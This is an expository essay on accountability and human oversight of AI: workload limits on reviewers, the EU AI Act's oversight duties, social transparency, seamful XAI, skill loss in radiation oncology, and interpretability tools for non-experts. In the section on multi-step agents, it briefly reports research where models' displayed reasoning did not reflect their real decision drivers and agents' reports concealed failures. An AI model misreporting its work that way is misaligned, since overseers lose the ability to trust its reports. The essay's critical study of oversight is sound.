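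Suppose an analyst has to approve or reject 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which gives her two minutes for each. A proper check takes ten minutes, so she can check only 48, or one in five. If 8% of the recommendations are wrong, there are about 19 errors, and she will find about four of them by checking one in five at random. Her employer could blame her for any of the other 15, since she approved them, but she did not have time to find them all. Whoever decided that one analyst could handle 240 recommendations controlled how many errors got through.

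A company could exploit the principle that accountability follows control. It could give staff an override button and claim that they were in control, or avoid learning about the model and claim that the company itself had no control. Accountability therefore also has to follow the power to decide how much control other people have. The employer would then be accountable for giving the analyst so little time, while she would still answer for how she used it.

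### How explanations help a forum or shift the blame

An explanation can help a forum at each stage of the accountability relationship Bovens describes. If the hospital's records show that "normal blood pressure" lowered the patient's score, an investigator can ask where the reading came from and discover that nobody took one. Without this record, the investigator may conclude that the nurse should have looked at the patient more carefully. The investigator needs to know what the nurse saw at the time, because an explanation generated months later may come from an updated model.

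The same explanation can be used against the nurse. Suppose her screen had listed "blood pressure: normal (assumed)" among twelve other factors. The hospital could then say that she was told. This would be reasonable if the label was prominent and she had time to take the reading. If she had 30 seconds for each patient and no training in what "assumed" meant, the label would have given her no real control and would mainly serve as evidence against her. A hospital can check for this problem before an accident by watching whether nurses notice the label and act on it.

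There is little direct evidence on whether explanations help with accountability or shift blame to users. Few of the publications that Langer and colleagues reviewed had tested whether explanations help, and Stewart's court cases can't settle the question. The evidence that they shift blame consists mostly of arguments and individual cases like Elish's.

Researchers could test both effects in one experiment by giving several panels the same accident to investigate and showing half of them the explanation that was on the nurse's screen. They would then compare how many panels in each group found the invented reading and how much each panel blamed the nurse.

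### Laws that require human oversight

Many policies on AI require a person to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, so the policies provide false reassurance and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms. They also let agencies and vendors shift accountability to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

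The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight but divides the duties between organisations. A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the triage case, the deployer is the hospital and not the nurse. Three articles on high-risk systems are especially relevant:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
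|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system and keep its logs. Employers must also inform workers before using it in the workplace |
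| 86 | Deployer | Give people significantly and adversely affected by certain decisions a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

These duties partly answer Green. A hospital that assigned oversight to nurses without the authority to overrule the score would breach Article 26, whatever their job descriptions said. But none of the three articles requires a provider or deployer to show by experiment that overseers catch enough mistakes. How well the duties work will depend largely on what regulators accept as effective oversight.

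Article 86 could help the patient more than the data protection right that CK relied on, because it also covers decisions in which a person considers the AI's output. It gives her a right to an explanation, but not to have the decision changed. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. The list would probably not include Kuro or Atlas, so employees like those at SalesCorp and SecureCorp would have to rely on their contracts and employment law.

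Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. Articles 14 and 26 follow these dates. Article 86 is less clear. It is in a separate chapter, so the postponement may not formally cover it, but it depends on the same list of high-risk uses. Anyone who invokes it before December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

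### Sharing accountability within and between organisations

Healthcare shows the problem of many hands clearly, because separate organisations often collect the data, build the model and treat the patient. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, point out that each has its own authorities to answer to, but no authority oversees the whole chain. They divide accountability into three levels:

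- **Product:** the quality and safety of the data, the model and the treatment plan.
- **Process:** how each organisation developed and used its product, which audits and records can show.
- **Decision:** what happened to a particular patient.

Bagave and colleagues would keep separate organisations accountable for their own products and processes, but make the AI team and the clinicians jointly accountable for decisions. Clinicians usually take the risk now, even though they can't fully examine the AI that affects their judgement. Bagave and colleagues hope that joint accountability will discourage scapegoating and encourage the two groups to share information. They regard explainability as a tool for this communication, not a complete solution.

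The proposal deals with the nurse's problem better than the patient's. If several organisations are jointly accountable, each can tell the patient to ask another. Bagave and colleagues observe that patients experience the system as a single entity, so it would make sense for the hospital to answer to the patient first and then settle with the developer and vendor who owes what. The researchers acknowledge that their framework has no empirical grounding yet, so it is unknown whether joint accountability would reduce scapegoating or only make it harder to find out who made a mistake.

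Staff in an organisation can share the work of explaining an AI output. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* calls for "keeping the organization in the loop" as well as the individual user. It describes specialists who interpret AI outputs together, adapt their workflows and refine the rules for improving the system. Under this approach, a nurse who doubted a score could pass it to a colleague whose job included finding out how the software had calculated it, and the hospital would be accountable for making such a colleague available.

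The chapter also warns that management's rules take effect only as far as staff adopt them in everyday practice. A hospital could appoint someone to explain scores and find that nurses never call that person because calling slows the queue. An investigator should therefore ask what staff normally do as well as what the policy requires.

### AI agents that take many steps between checks

Oversight becomes harder when an AI carries out a whole task instead of recommending a single decision. AI agents can plan a task, use other software and take many actions before a person looks at the result. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps between checks, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so roughly four tasks in ten will contain at least one mistake. The person who checks the result has to notice any mistake, possibly after the agent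 has deleted a file or sent a payment.

Asking users to approve every step also works poorly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep receiving requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Users also have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals, and it produces plans, messages and results faster than they can read them. Many products come with a warning to check for mistakes but give users almost no practical way to do so.

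The agent's own explanation may be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's displayed reasoning did not reflect what had determined its actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. A forum that relied on these explanations could blame the wrong person, so it also needs records that the agent did not write, such as logs of the commands that other software received.

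Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. As users delegate more work, they practise less and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. Developers who train later models on users' approvals may reinforce the problem, because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and some of the evidence on AI agents is preliminary. But loss of skill is a familiar problem in aviation, and Flight 447 may be an example.

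They want developers to make users pause at important points and to design interfaces that help them keep track of the agent. Organisations that use agents should rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them maintain their skills. These measures would make a user's control more real, and they also clarify who should answer for what. If an agent sends a wrong payment after a user has approved 200 routine requests that morning, the user's last click is weak evidence of who was at fault. An investigator should also ask who allowed the agent to make payments, and why approving a payment required no more attention than approving a routine request.

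## Showing colleagues' past decisions and a system's known mismatches

Much of the information an investigator looks for after a mistake would have been useful to the person who made it. A triage nurse might treat a low score differently if she knew that a colleague had overruled a similar one last week, or that scores tend to be too low for patients who need an interpreter. The researchers behind the six-block framework have helped develop ways to show her both. Social transparency displays colleagues' past decisions beside the AI's output, while seamful XAI tells users about selected mismatches between the designers' assumptions and the conditions in which the system is used.

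### Who did what, when and why

Social transparency builds on older research into how people who share software benefit from seeing each other's activities. In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues applied the idea to AI. They interviewed 29 AI users and practitioners about an imagined tool that recommends prices for cloud software. Ehsan and Riedl later reused the tool's screen for the story of the seller Aziz.

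The top of the screen showed the sale, the recommended price and the features that had most influenced it. Below were a count of how many teammates had sold at the recommended price and notes on three past decisions. Each note had four elements, which the researchers called the 4W:

| Element | Example | What Aziz could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Jess, a director | Whether he has the authority to do the same |
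| What | Sold below the recommended price, at a loss | How far a colleague departed from the AI |
| When | During the pandemic | Whether the circumstances still apply |
| Why | Budget cuts | What the model may not have known |

Ehsan and colleagues used the interviews to describe three levels of context that such notes make visible:

- **Technological:** users see where colleagues accepted or rejected the AI's output, which could help them judge how far to trust it.
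- **Decision:** colleagues' reasons could help users make a sounder decision or contest the AI's recommendation.
- **Organisational:** users learn how the organisation handles such cases, which could help staff act together.

The interviewees saw only a mock-up, so they could say what they would find useful but not whether the notes would improve their decisions. The 2021 paper claims only that social transparency can "potentially" calibrate trust. Three years later, Ehsan and Riedl cited the same study as having found that social transparency helped people calibrate their trust, which is a stronger claim than interviews about a mock-up can support. SalesCorp and SecureCorp later added such notes and saw much more use of their tools, but neither company measured whether people relied on the tools appropriately.

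### A fifth W for language models

The four questions suit a team whose members all receive recommendations from the same tool better than they suit someone talking privately to a chatbot. *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) proposes a fifth W for language models, "which", covering the social role and persona that people assign to the model. A role is the behaviour people expect from the model in a particular setting, such as a psychiatrist's, and a persona is the personality it presents, such as polite or caring. Designers and users may assign different roles and personas to the same application.

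Their example is a person with depression who treats an application as a digital psychiatrist, although its designers meant it only to provide therapeutic support. The person may then expect expert advice and real concern, but Ferrario and colleagues argue that a language model has neither psychiatric expertise nor genuine empathy. Philosophers could dispute parts of that argument, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The application isn't allowed to prescribe medication and isn't bound by a psychiatrist's code of conduct, and that is reason enough to correct the user's impression.

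Ferrario and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. A company could consult different kinds of users and then publish a list of appropriate and inappropriate roles and personas for its application, with examples. It could also develop software that looks for signs of a mistaken role during the conversation and warns the user when the risk passes a threshold. They recommend comparing these warnings with an ordinary disclaimer, but they have not tested either method. The warning software would have to analyse what vulnerable people say in private, so a company should first find out whether a clear description of the application's role works well enough.

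### Finding a seam and deciding whether to show it

The fifth W concerns a mismatch between what designers intended and what users believe. Seamful XAI deals with such mismatches, or seams, more generally. It comes from an older design tradition, which Ehsan and Riedl illustrate with a map of the Wi-Fi signal in a house. People who know where the dead zones are can avoid working there, instead of expecting perfect coverage and repeatedly losing the connection.

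With four co-authors, Ehsan (2022), in *Seamful XAI*, turned this idea into a design process. Ehsan and Riedl describe its three steps, which a hospital could apply to the invented triage tool as follows:

1. **Imagine a breakdown.** The team asks what could go wrong once people use the system. For example, a seriously ill patient who needs an interpreter might get a low score and wait too long.
2. **Work back to the seam.** The team asks what it could do to make this breakdown happen. It could train the model to treat a long list of symptoms as a sign of serious illness, then check only its average accuracy. The team assigns each cause to a stage in the system's life, such as data collection or deployment. It then describes the gap between expectation and reality. The designers expected longer notes to mean sicker patients, but notes are also longer when the nurse and patient share a language.
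3. **Choose what to reveal.** The team decides which seams to show users and which to hide, based on what would help users act, contest an output or adapt the system to their own purposes.

Asking a team to plan a failure gives it a definite task instead of an open-ended worry. The last step also distinguishes this process from many others in responsible AI, which stop once a team has identified the gaps.

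Ehsan and his co-authors tried the process with 43 participants in a design exercise on a virtual whiteboard. The researchers supplied sample breakdowns, guiding questions and examples of seams for each of six stages. Participants explained why they would reveal a particular seam and which user goal that would serve. Ehsan and Riedl report that the process helped reveal the AI's blind spots, gave users more options for action, and helped people anticipate and reduce harms. These benefits are plausible, but a design exercise can't show that users make fewer mistakes when they see the seams participants chose.

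The Wi-Fi map also makes the idea look easier than it is. A person in a dead zone soon notices the lost connection and can move to another room. A nurse gets no such signal when a score is wrong, and if she is warned that scores may be too low for some patients, she still doesn't know by how much. She needs an action that doesn't depend on the score, such as asking a doctor to see, within 15 minutes, every patient who needs an interpreter.

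Some seams are faults. If the hospital can retrain the model or stop it from counting symptoms, it should do that instead of asking nurses to correct for the problem hundreds of times a week. A warning is more suitable while the hospital is working on a repair, or when none is possible.

The freedom to hide seams needs a limit too. A designer might, for good reason, hide from nurses that the tool's monthly reports arrive a day late, since they have no use for that warning and it could distract them from a more important one. But a vendor might prefer to hide whatever would embarrass it. A sensible compromise would be to give the hospital and its auditors the full list of known seams, and show nurses the ones they can act on.

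### A year of AI-assisted cancer treatment

The longest study of social transparency so far comes from radiation oncology, in which doctors use radiation to destroy tumours. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) follows a commercial AI tool, called RadPlan in the paper, through its first year of routine use in a hospital system with five sites. RadPlan drafts a plan for how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and staff review and adjust it. The study involved 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who design treatment plans. It included 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which staff described their thoughts as they worked.

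With RadPlan, planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. But one dosimetrist, who normally produced three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He said he used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, and that this now happened less often.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without RadPlan, they took longer than they used to. Some staff also feared becoming "button-pushers". Experienced clinicians seemed better at knowing when to distrust the tool, while some junior staff felt too secure even in difficult cases. This is especially worrying because junior staff may never develop the skills that senior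 staff are losing.

Ehsan and colleagues call the early changes "asymptomatic" because the hospital's performance figures didn't reveal them. They describe these changes progressing to lasting loss of skill and then to a weaker professional identity. The evidence for the first two stages is fairly good for a qualitative study, because the researchers both interviewed people and watched them work. However, they don't report how fast the dosimetrists were before RadPlan arrived, so readers can't tell how much skill was lost.

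When staff raised concerns, the researchers added a 4W display beside RadPlan's predictions. Clinicians said it helped them see factors RadPlan could not account for, such as visa restrictions that affected an international patient's treatment. They also said that watching colleagues handle complex cases made them less likely to follow RadPlan blindly and sharpened their manual skills. Seeing others override it reminded some clinicians that their own quick approvals might mean they were becoming less vigilant.

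These benefits seem limited, because staff were already reviewing 4W records at the third workshop, in month six, and the dosimetrists still reported losing skill by month nine. The display may have slowed the decline, but it evidently did not prevent it for everyone. The hospital system could have given the researchers a comparison by introducing the display at two or three of its five sites first.

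Reading about a colleague's correction gives a dosimetrist little practice in making one, so it isn't surprising that the display fell short. Some staff had found more direct remedies. One person made at least one plan a week without RadPlan. A physicist organised a weekly bet in which the team predicted RadPlan's output before running it, with a coffee for the closest guess.

Ehsan and colleagues accept that social transparency does not address the causes of the problem. With the staff, they developed a broader set of measures to detect declining vigilance, contain it and rebuild skills. For example, a run of instant approvals could trigger a review without the AI, and staff could use some of the time RadPlan saved for monthly practice. Seven new participants from healthcare and ten from software teams worked through scenarios using these measures and found them useful. It is still unknown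 whether the measures preserve skills over several years.

### Surveillance and overload

A record of who overruled the AI is useful to colleagues, but a manager could also use it to decide whom to discipline. To reduce this risk, the oncology researchers let clinicians but not management see the records, allowed people to hide their names, and kept the data separate from performance measures. Clinicians called the result "safe enough".

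These safeguards have drawbacks and limits. Names or job titles help readers decide how much weight to give a note. SecureCorp's notes gave the colleague's years of experience, which preserved some of this information without a name. But if a team had only one physicist with 21 years of experience, everyone would know who wrote the note.

The records may not stay with clinicians either. One oncology team used theirs to resist a staff cut, partly by pointing to 23 breaches of dose limits that RadPlan had missed in one month. This was a good use of the records, but it brought them into a dispute with management, and an administrator could later ask for them to find out who approves plans too quickly. A written policy that staff can enforce should therefore bar using the records for discipline. Otherwise staff may write reasons that protect them instead of their real ones, which would make the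 notes much less useful.

Reading 20 relevant notes at 15 seconds each would also add five minutes to a seller's work on a recommendation. A summary such as "65% of colleagues rejected this price" is much quicker to read, but it omits the reasons, which the seller needs to tell whether his case is different. It would probably be best to show a few notes on the most similar cases, including at least one from a colleague who accepted the recommendation and one from a colleague who rejected it. Someone would still have to define "similar" and remove notes about faults that a later version of the model no longer has.

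### How colleagues can copy a mistake

Colleagues' decisions can also mislead people who are reasoning well. Suppose several analysts consider, one after another, whether Atlas is right to recommend closing a certain kind of port. Each gathers their own evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each analyst sees what earlier colleagues decided but not their evidence. If those decisions and the analyst's own evidence balance out, the analyst goes with their own evidence.

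The first analyst has only their own evidence. If the second one's evidence disagrees with the first one's decision, the two cancel out, so the second also follows their own evidence. This leaves three possibilities:

| First two decisions | Chance | What the third analyst should do |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Follow them |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Follow them |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | Follow their own evidence |

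The third analyst should follow two colleagues who agree, even if the third analyst's own evidence points the other way. That evidence cancels out one colleague's and leaves the other's, so there is a 70% chance that the colleagues are right. But then nobody can tell from the third analyst's decision what that analyst found. The fourth analyst and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the third, so they all copy the first two, and in 9% of cases they copy a mistake.

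If the first two disagree, the process starts again with the next two. In the long run, the group settles on the wrong answer in 9 out of every 58 cases, or about 16%. An analyst working alone is wrong 30% of the time, so the notes help each person who reads them. But adding more notes doesn't make the group more accurate. If 11 analysts had decided independently, the majority would have been wrong only about 8% of the time. The screen doesn't show whether 11 colleagues agree because they copied each other or because they reached the same conclusion separately.

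Real notes include reasons, which should help because a fourth analyst who reads "followed the first two" knows to ignore that note. But few people will admit to copying. Real analysts also see the AI's recommendation before deciding, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The oncology clinicians thought their habit of challenging each other was enough to prevent groupthink. They may be right about their own hospital, but junior sellers who found Kuro "godlike" might be just as reluctant to disagree with a director.

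A company can reduce copying by asking users to record a provisional decision before the notes appear. It can then show how many colleagues had chosen each option before they saw anyone else's view. It should also show how past decisions turned out, as SecureCorp did. If closing a port cut off a client three times, that should count for more than ten approvals. Provisional decisions would add a minute or so to each case, so the company might ask for them only in borderline or high-stakes ones.

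### Whether colleagues' notes explain anything

The notes may not be explanations, even if they improve decisions. The argument for counting them as part of an explanation is that an AI system in use includes the people who work with the model (Ehsan and Riedl call this a human-AI assemblage), so explaining what the system did requires explaining what those people did too.

The most obvious weakness of this argument is that "system" can change meaning partway through. An applicant who asks why a lender's system refused her may mean its software, whereas Ehsan and Riedl also include the staff and their rules. The argument is sound if "system" has their wider meaning throughout, but then it doesn't show that an explanation of the software is incomplete as an explanation of the software. A mechanic can fully explain why a car's brakes failed without discussing the driver, although someone investigating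 the crash would need to know about both.

Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question, so it is important to specify the question. In their 2021 scenario, the seller first wonders why she should trust the recommended price. After the client rejects her bid, the researchers ask why her decision failed. Both questions differ from why the model recommended that price, and her colleagues' notes help answer only some of these questions.

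| Aziz's company wants to know | What colleagues' notes offer | What an explanation of the model offers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model recommend $1,000,000? | Almost nothing | The factors that produced the figure, if the method is accurate |
| Should Aziz offer that price? | Reasons why others accepted or rejected similar prices | A chance to spot a missing or mistaken factor |
| Why did Aziz offer less? | A good account, if he recorded his own reasons | Only the recommendation he started from |

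The first row is confirmed by imagining that a vendor replaced the pricing model with a different one that recommended exactly the same prices. The colleagues' notes would stay the same, even though the reasons for the prices had changed. Ehsan and Riedl regard it as an advantage that social transparency works even when nobody can see inside the model. This does help the seller, but it also means that the seller can't learn from the notes what happened inside the model.

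The second row also shows that the notes are closer to advice than to explanation when Aziz first reads them, because he hasn't made an offer yet. Once he has acted and added his own note, the record helps explain what the company did.

Auditors often need to know what a model's decisions depend on. Suppose a lender's model uses applicants' postcodes in a way that disadvantages an ethnic minority. Loan officers review each refusal, see a short credit history and record it as a good reason to agree with the model. Their notes would be sincere, and they would make the lender's decisions look careful. An auditor would discover the problem only by testing the model, for example by changing the postcode while keeping everything else the same. The notes might still help the auditor decide where to look, particularly if officers often overruled the model for applicants from one area.

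The law can require an account of how a system produced its output and an account of how people use that output. The Court of Justice said CK was entitled to an explanation of her credit assessment, which colleagues' notes could not have given her. Article 86 of the AI Act may require a hospital to explain a triage score's role in a decision, and the hospital could hardly do that without saying what nurses do with the score.

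The wider use of "explanation" is defensible when someone wants to know why an organisation made a decision. It becomes harmful if a company shows colleagues' notes, calls its AI explainable, and stops investigating the model. Companies can avoid this confusion by saying whether they are explaining a model's output or a decision, and by keeping the evidence for each.

### The proposal to abandon explainable AI

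Other critics also object to explanations of the model. In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues argued that XAI needs replacing because attempts to reform it may make its confusions worse. Part of their argument concerns methods that explain an opaque model using a second, simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, people could understand the original, so it would no longer be opaque. If the match is incomplete, the simpler model is unfaithful to the original, or nobody knows how faithful it is.

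They would replace such explanations with four lines of work:

- **Interactive AI**, in which experts test and certify how well a system performs instead of trying to explain it afterwards.
- **AI epistemology**, which would provide scientific foundations.
- **User-sensible AI**, which would adapt systems to particular communities of users, with help from experts.
- **Model-centred interpretability**, which would study a model's workings for technical purposes without claiming to explain the outside world.

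Afroogh and colleagues limit this criticism to explanations produced after the fact for complex models, and set aside broader conceptions of XAI, including human-centred ones. Although they don't do so directly, one could extend the criticism to human-centred XAI by arguing that if explanations of opaque models are misconceived, making them friendlier or adding colleagues' notes only prolongs the mistake.

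The extended criticism has some force against a product like Kuro, which kept its list of influential features on screen beside the new notes, but little against the notes themselves. The notes don't imitate the model, so the dilemma about faithfulness doesn't apply to them. A company could remove every feature list and keep its 4W display. User-sensible AI also sounds much like what human-centred researchers already recommend.

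The dilemma is less damaging to model explanations than it first appears, because an explanation can be faithful without being complete. A lender can check a counterfactual by running its model again. If the model approves the applicant once her debt is $3,000 lower, then the statement "you would have got the loan with $3,000 less debt" is exactly true of the model, even though the rest of the model remains as opaque as before. Many users need only a small part of the full explanation.

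The emphasis on testing is the most useful part of the proposal. The SecureCorp study did not compare Atlas's recommendations with their outcomes. That comparison would have helped analysts judge when to rely on Atlas more than another redesign of its explanations would. But analysts would still not have known why Atlas was wrong about a particular port, or who would take the blame, so testing complements the work on social context more than it replaces it.

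### What lay users gain from opening a language model

Ehsan and Riedl based part of their case for social context on the difficulty of looking inside large language models. They described Nadeem, a high-school student who wanted to use ChatGPT for his homework. They tested it for him by asking it to summarise one of their own papers. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and described a framework with three dimensions instead of two. Ehsan almost missed the second error, although he had helped write the paper. Ehsan and Riedl argued that the model's raw internal values would have meant nothing to Nadeem without a visualisation or summary he could understand.

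That qualification matters because *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced such a visualisation. It adapts two interpretability techniques for people without a background in machine learning. Both rely on language models processing text in a series of layers. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's internal state into a prediction of the next word or part of a word.

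The first technique, the logit lens, also applies this conversion to earlier layers, so users can see which words each intermediate state is closest to. For example, while one model processed a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the state at "Tower" in layer 20 was closest to "France", with "Paris" third. This shows information available at that point, but not whether the model will use it.

Activation patching tests whether an internal state is enough to change a model's answer. The user runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which it completes with "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". The user then drags one internal state from the first run to the same layer of the second. If the second answer changes to "Paris", that state was enough to change it. The result applies to one state in one pair of sentences, so it doesn't show that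 the model stores the information only there.

Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 non-experts to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular tool for teaching people how language models are built. The comparison of what participants knew afterwards was inconclusive, and the researchers claim neither that PatchLens taught better nor that the tools taught equally well. But 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users, and PatchLens users found the task less mentally demanding.

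Earlier trials showed that the results can be hard to interpret. In a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, nine of the ten who completed the exploration found signs of potentially interesting behaviour in a model, but one of the nine did not know how to draw firm conclusions about the model from them. Another participant, with a background in computer science, thought they understood language models less well after the workshop than before. That may have been progress, since several of the students who lost confidence had been among the most confident at the start.

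This evidence weakens the claim that lay people gain little from looking inside a language model. With a suitable interface, they can inspect a large model, change something and see the effect. They may also learn that it produces text one piece at a time. Lincroft and colleagues call this a seam, because a chat window shows users only the finished reply and they can easily misunderstand how the model produced it.

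The claim is better supported for people who need to make a decision. PatchLens works with models whose developers have published the weights, which excludes the commercial chatbots most people use. Its techniques work best when the answer is a single predictable word, so they are a poor fit for a page-long summary. The evaluation tested what people learned about language models, not whether they could tell a true answer from a false one.

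For Nadeem's problem, Ehsan and Riedl recommend working outside the model instead. Software can break a question into smaller ones that are easier to check, which gives users more chances to notice fabricated answers from an unreliable model. They cite research in which this helped users judge whether to trust an answer. Nadeem could do something similar by asking ChatGPT who wrote the paper and how many dimensions its framework has, then comparing the answers with the paper's first page.
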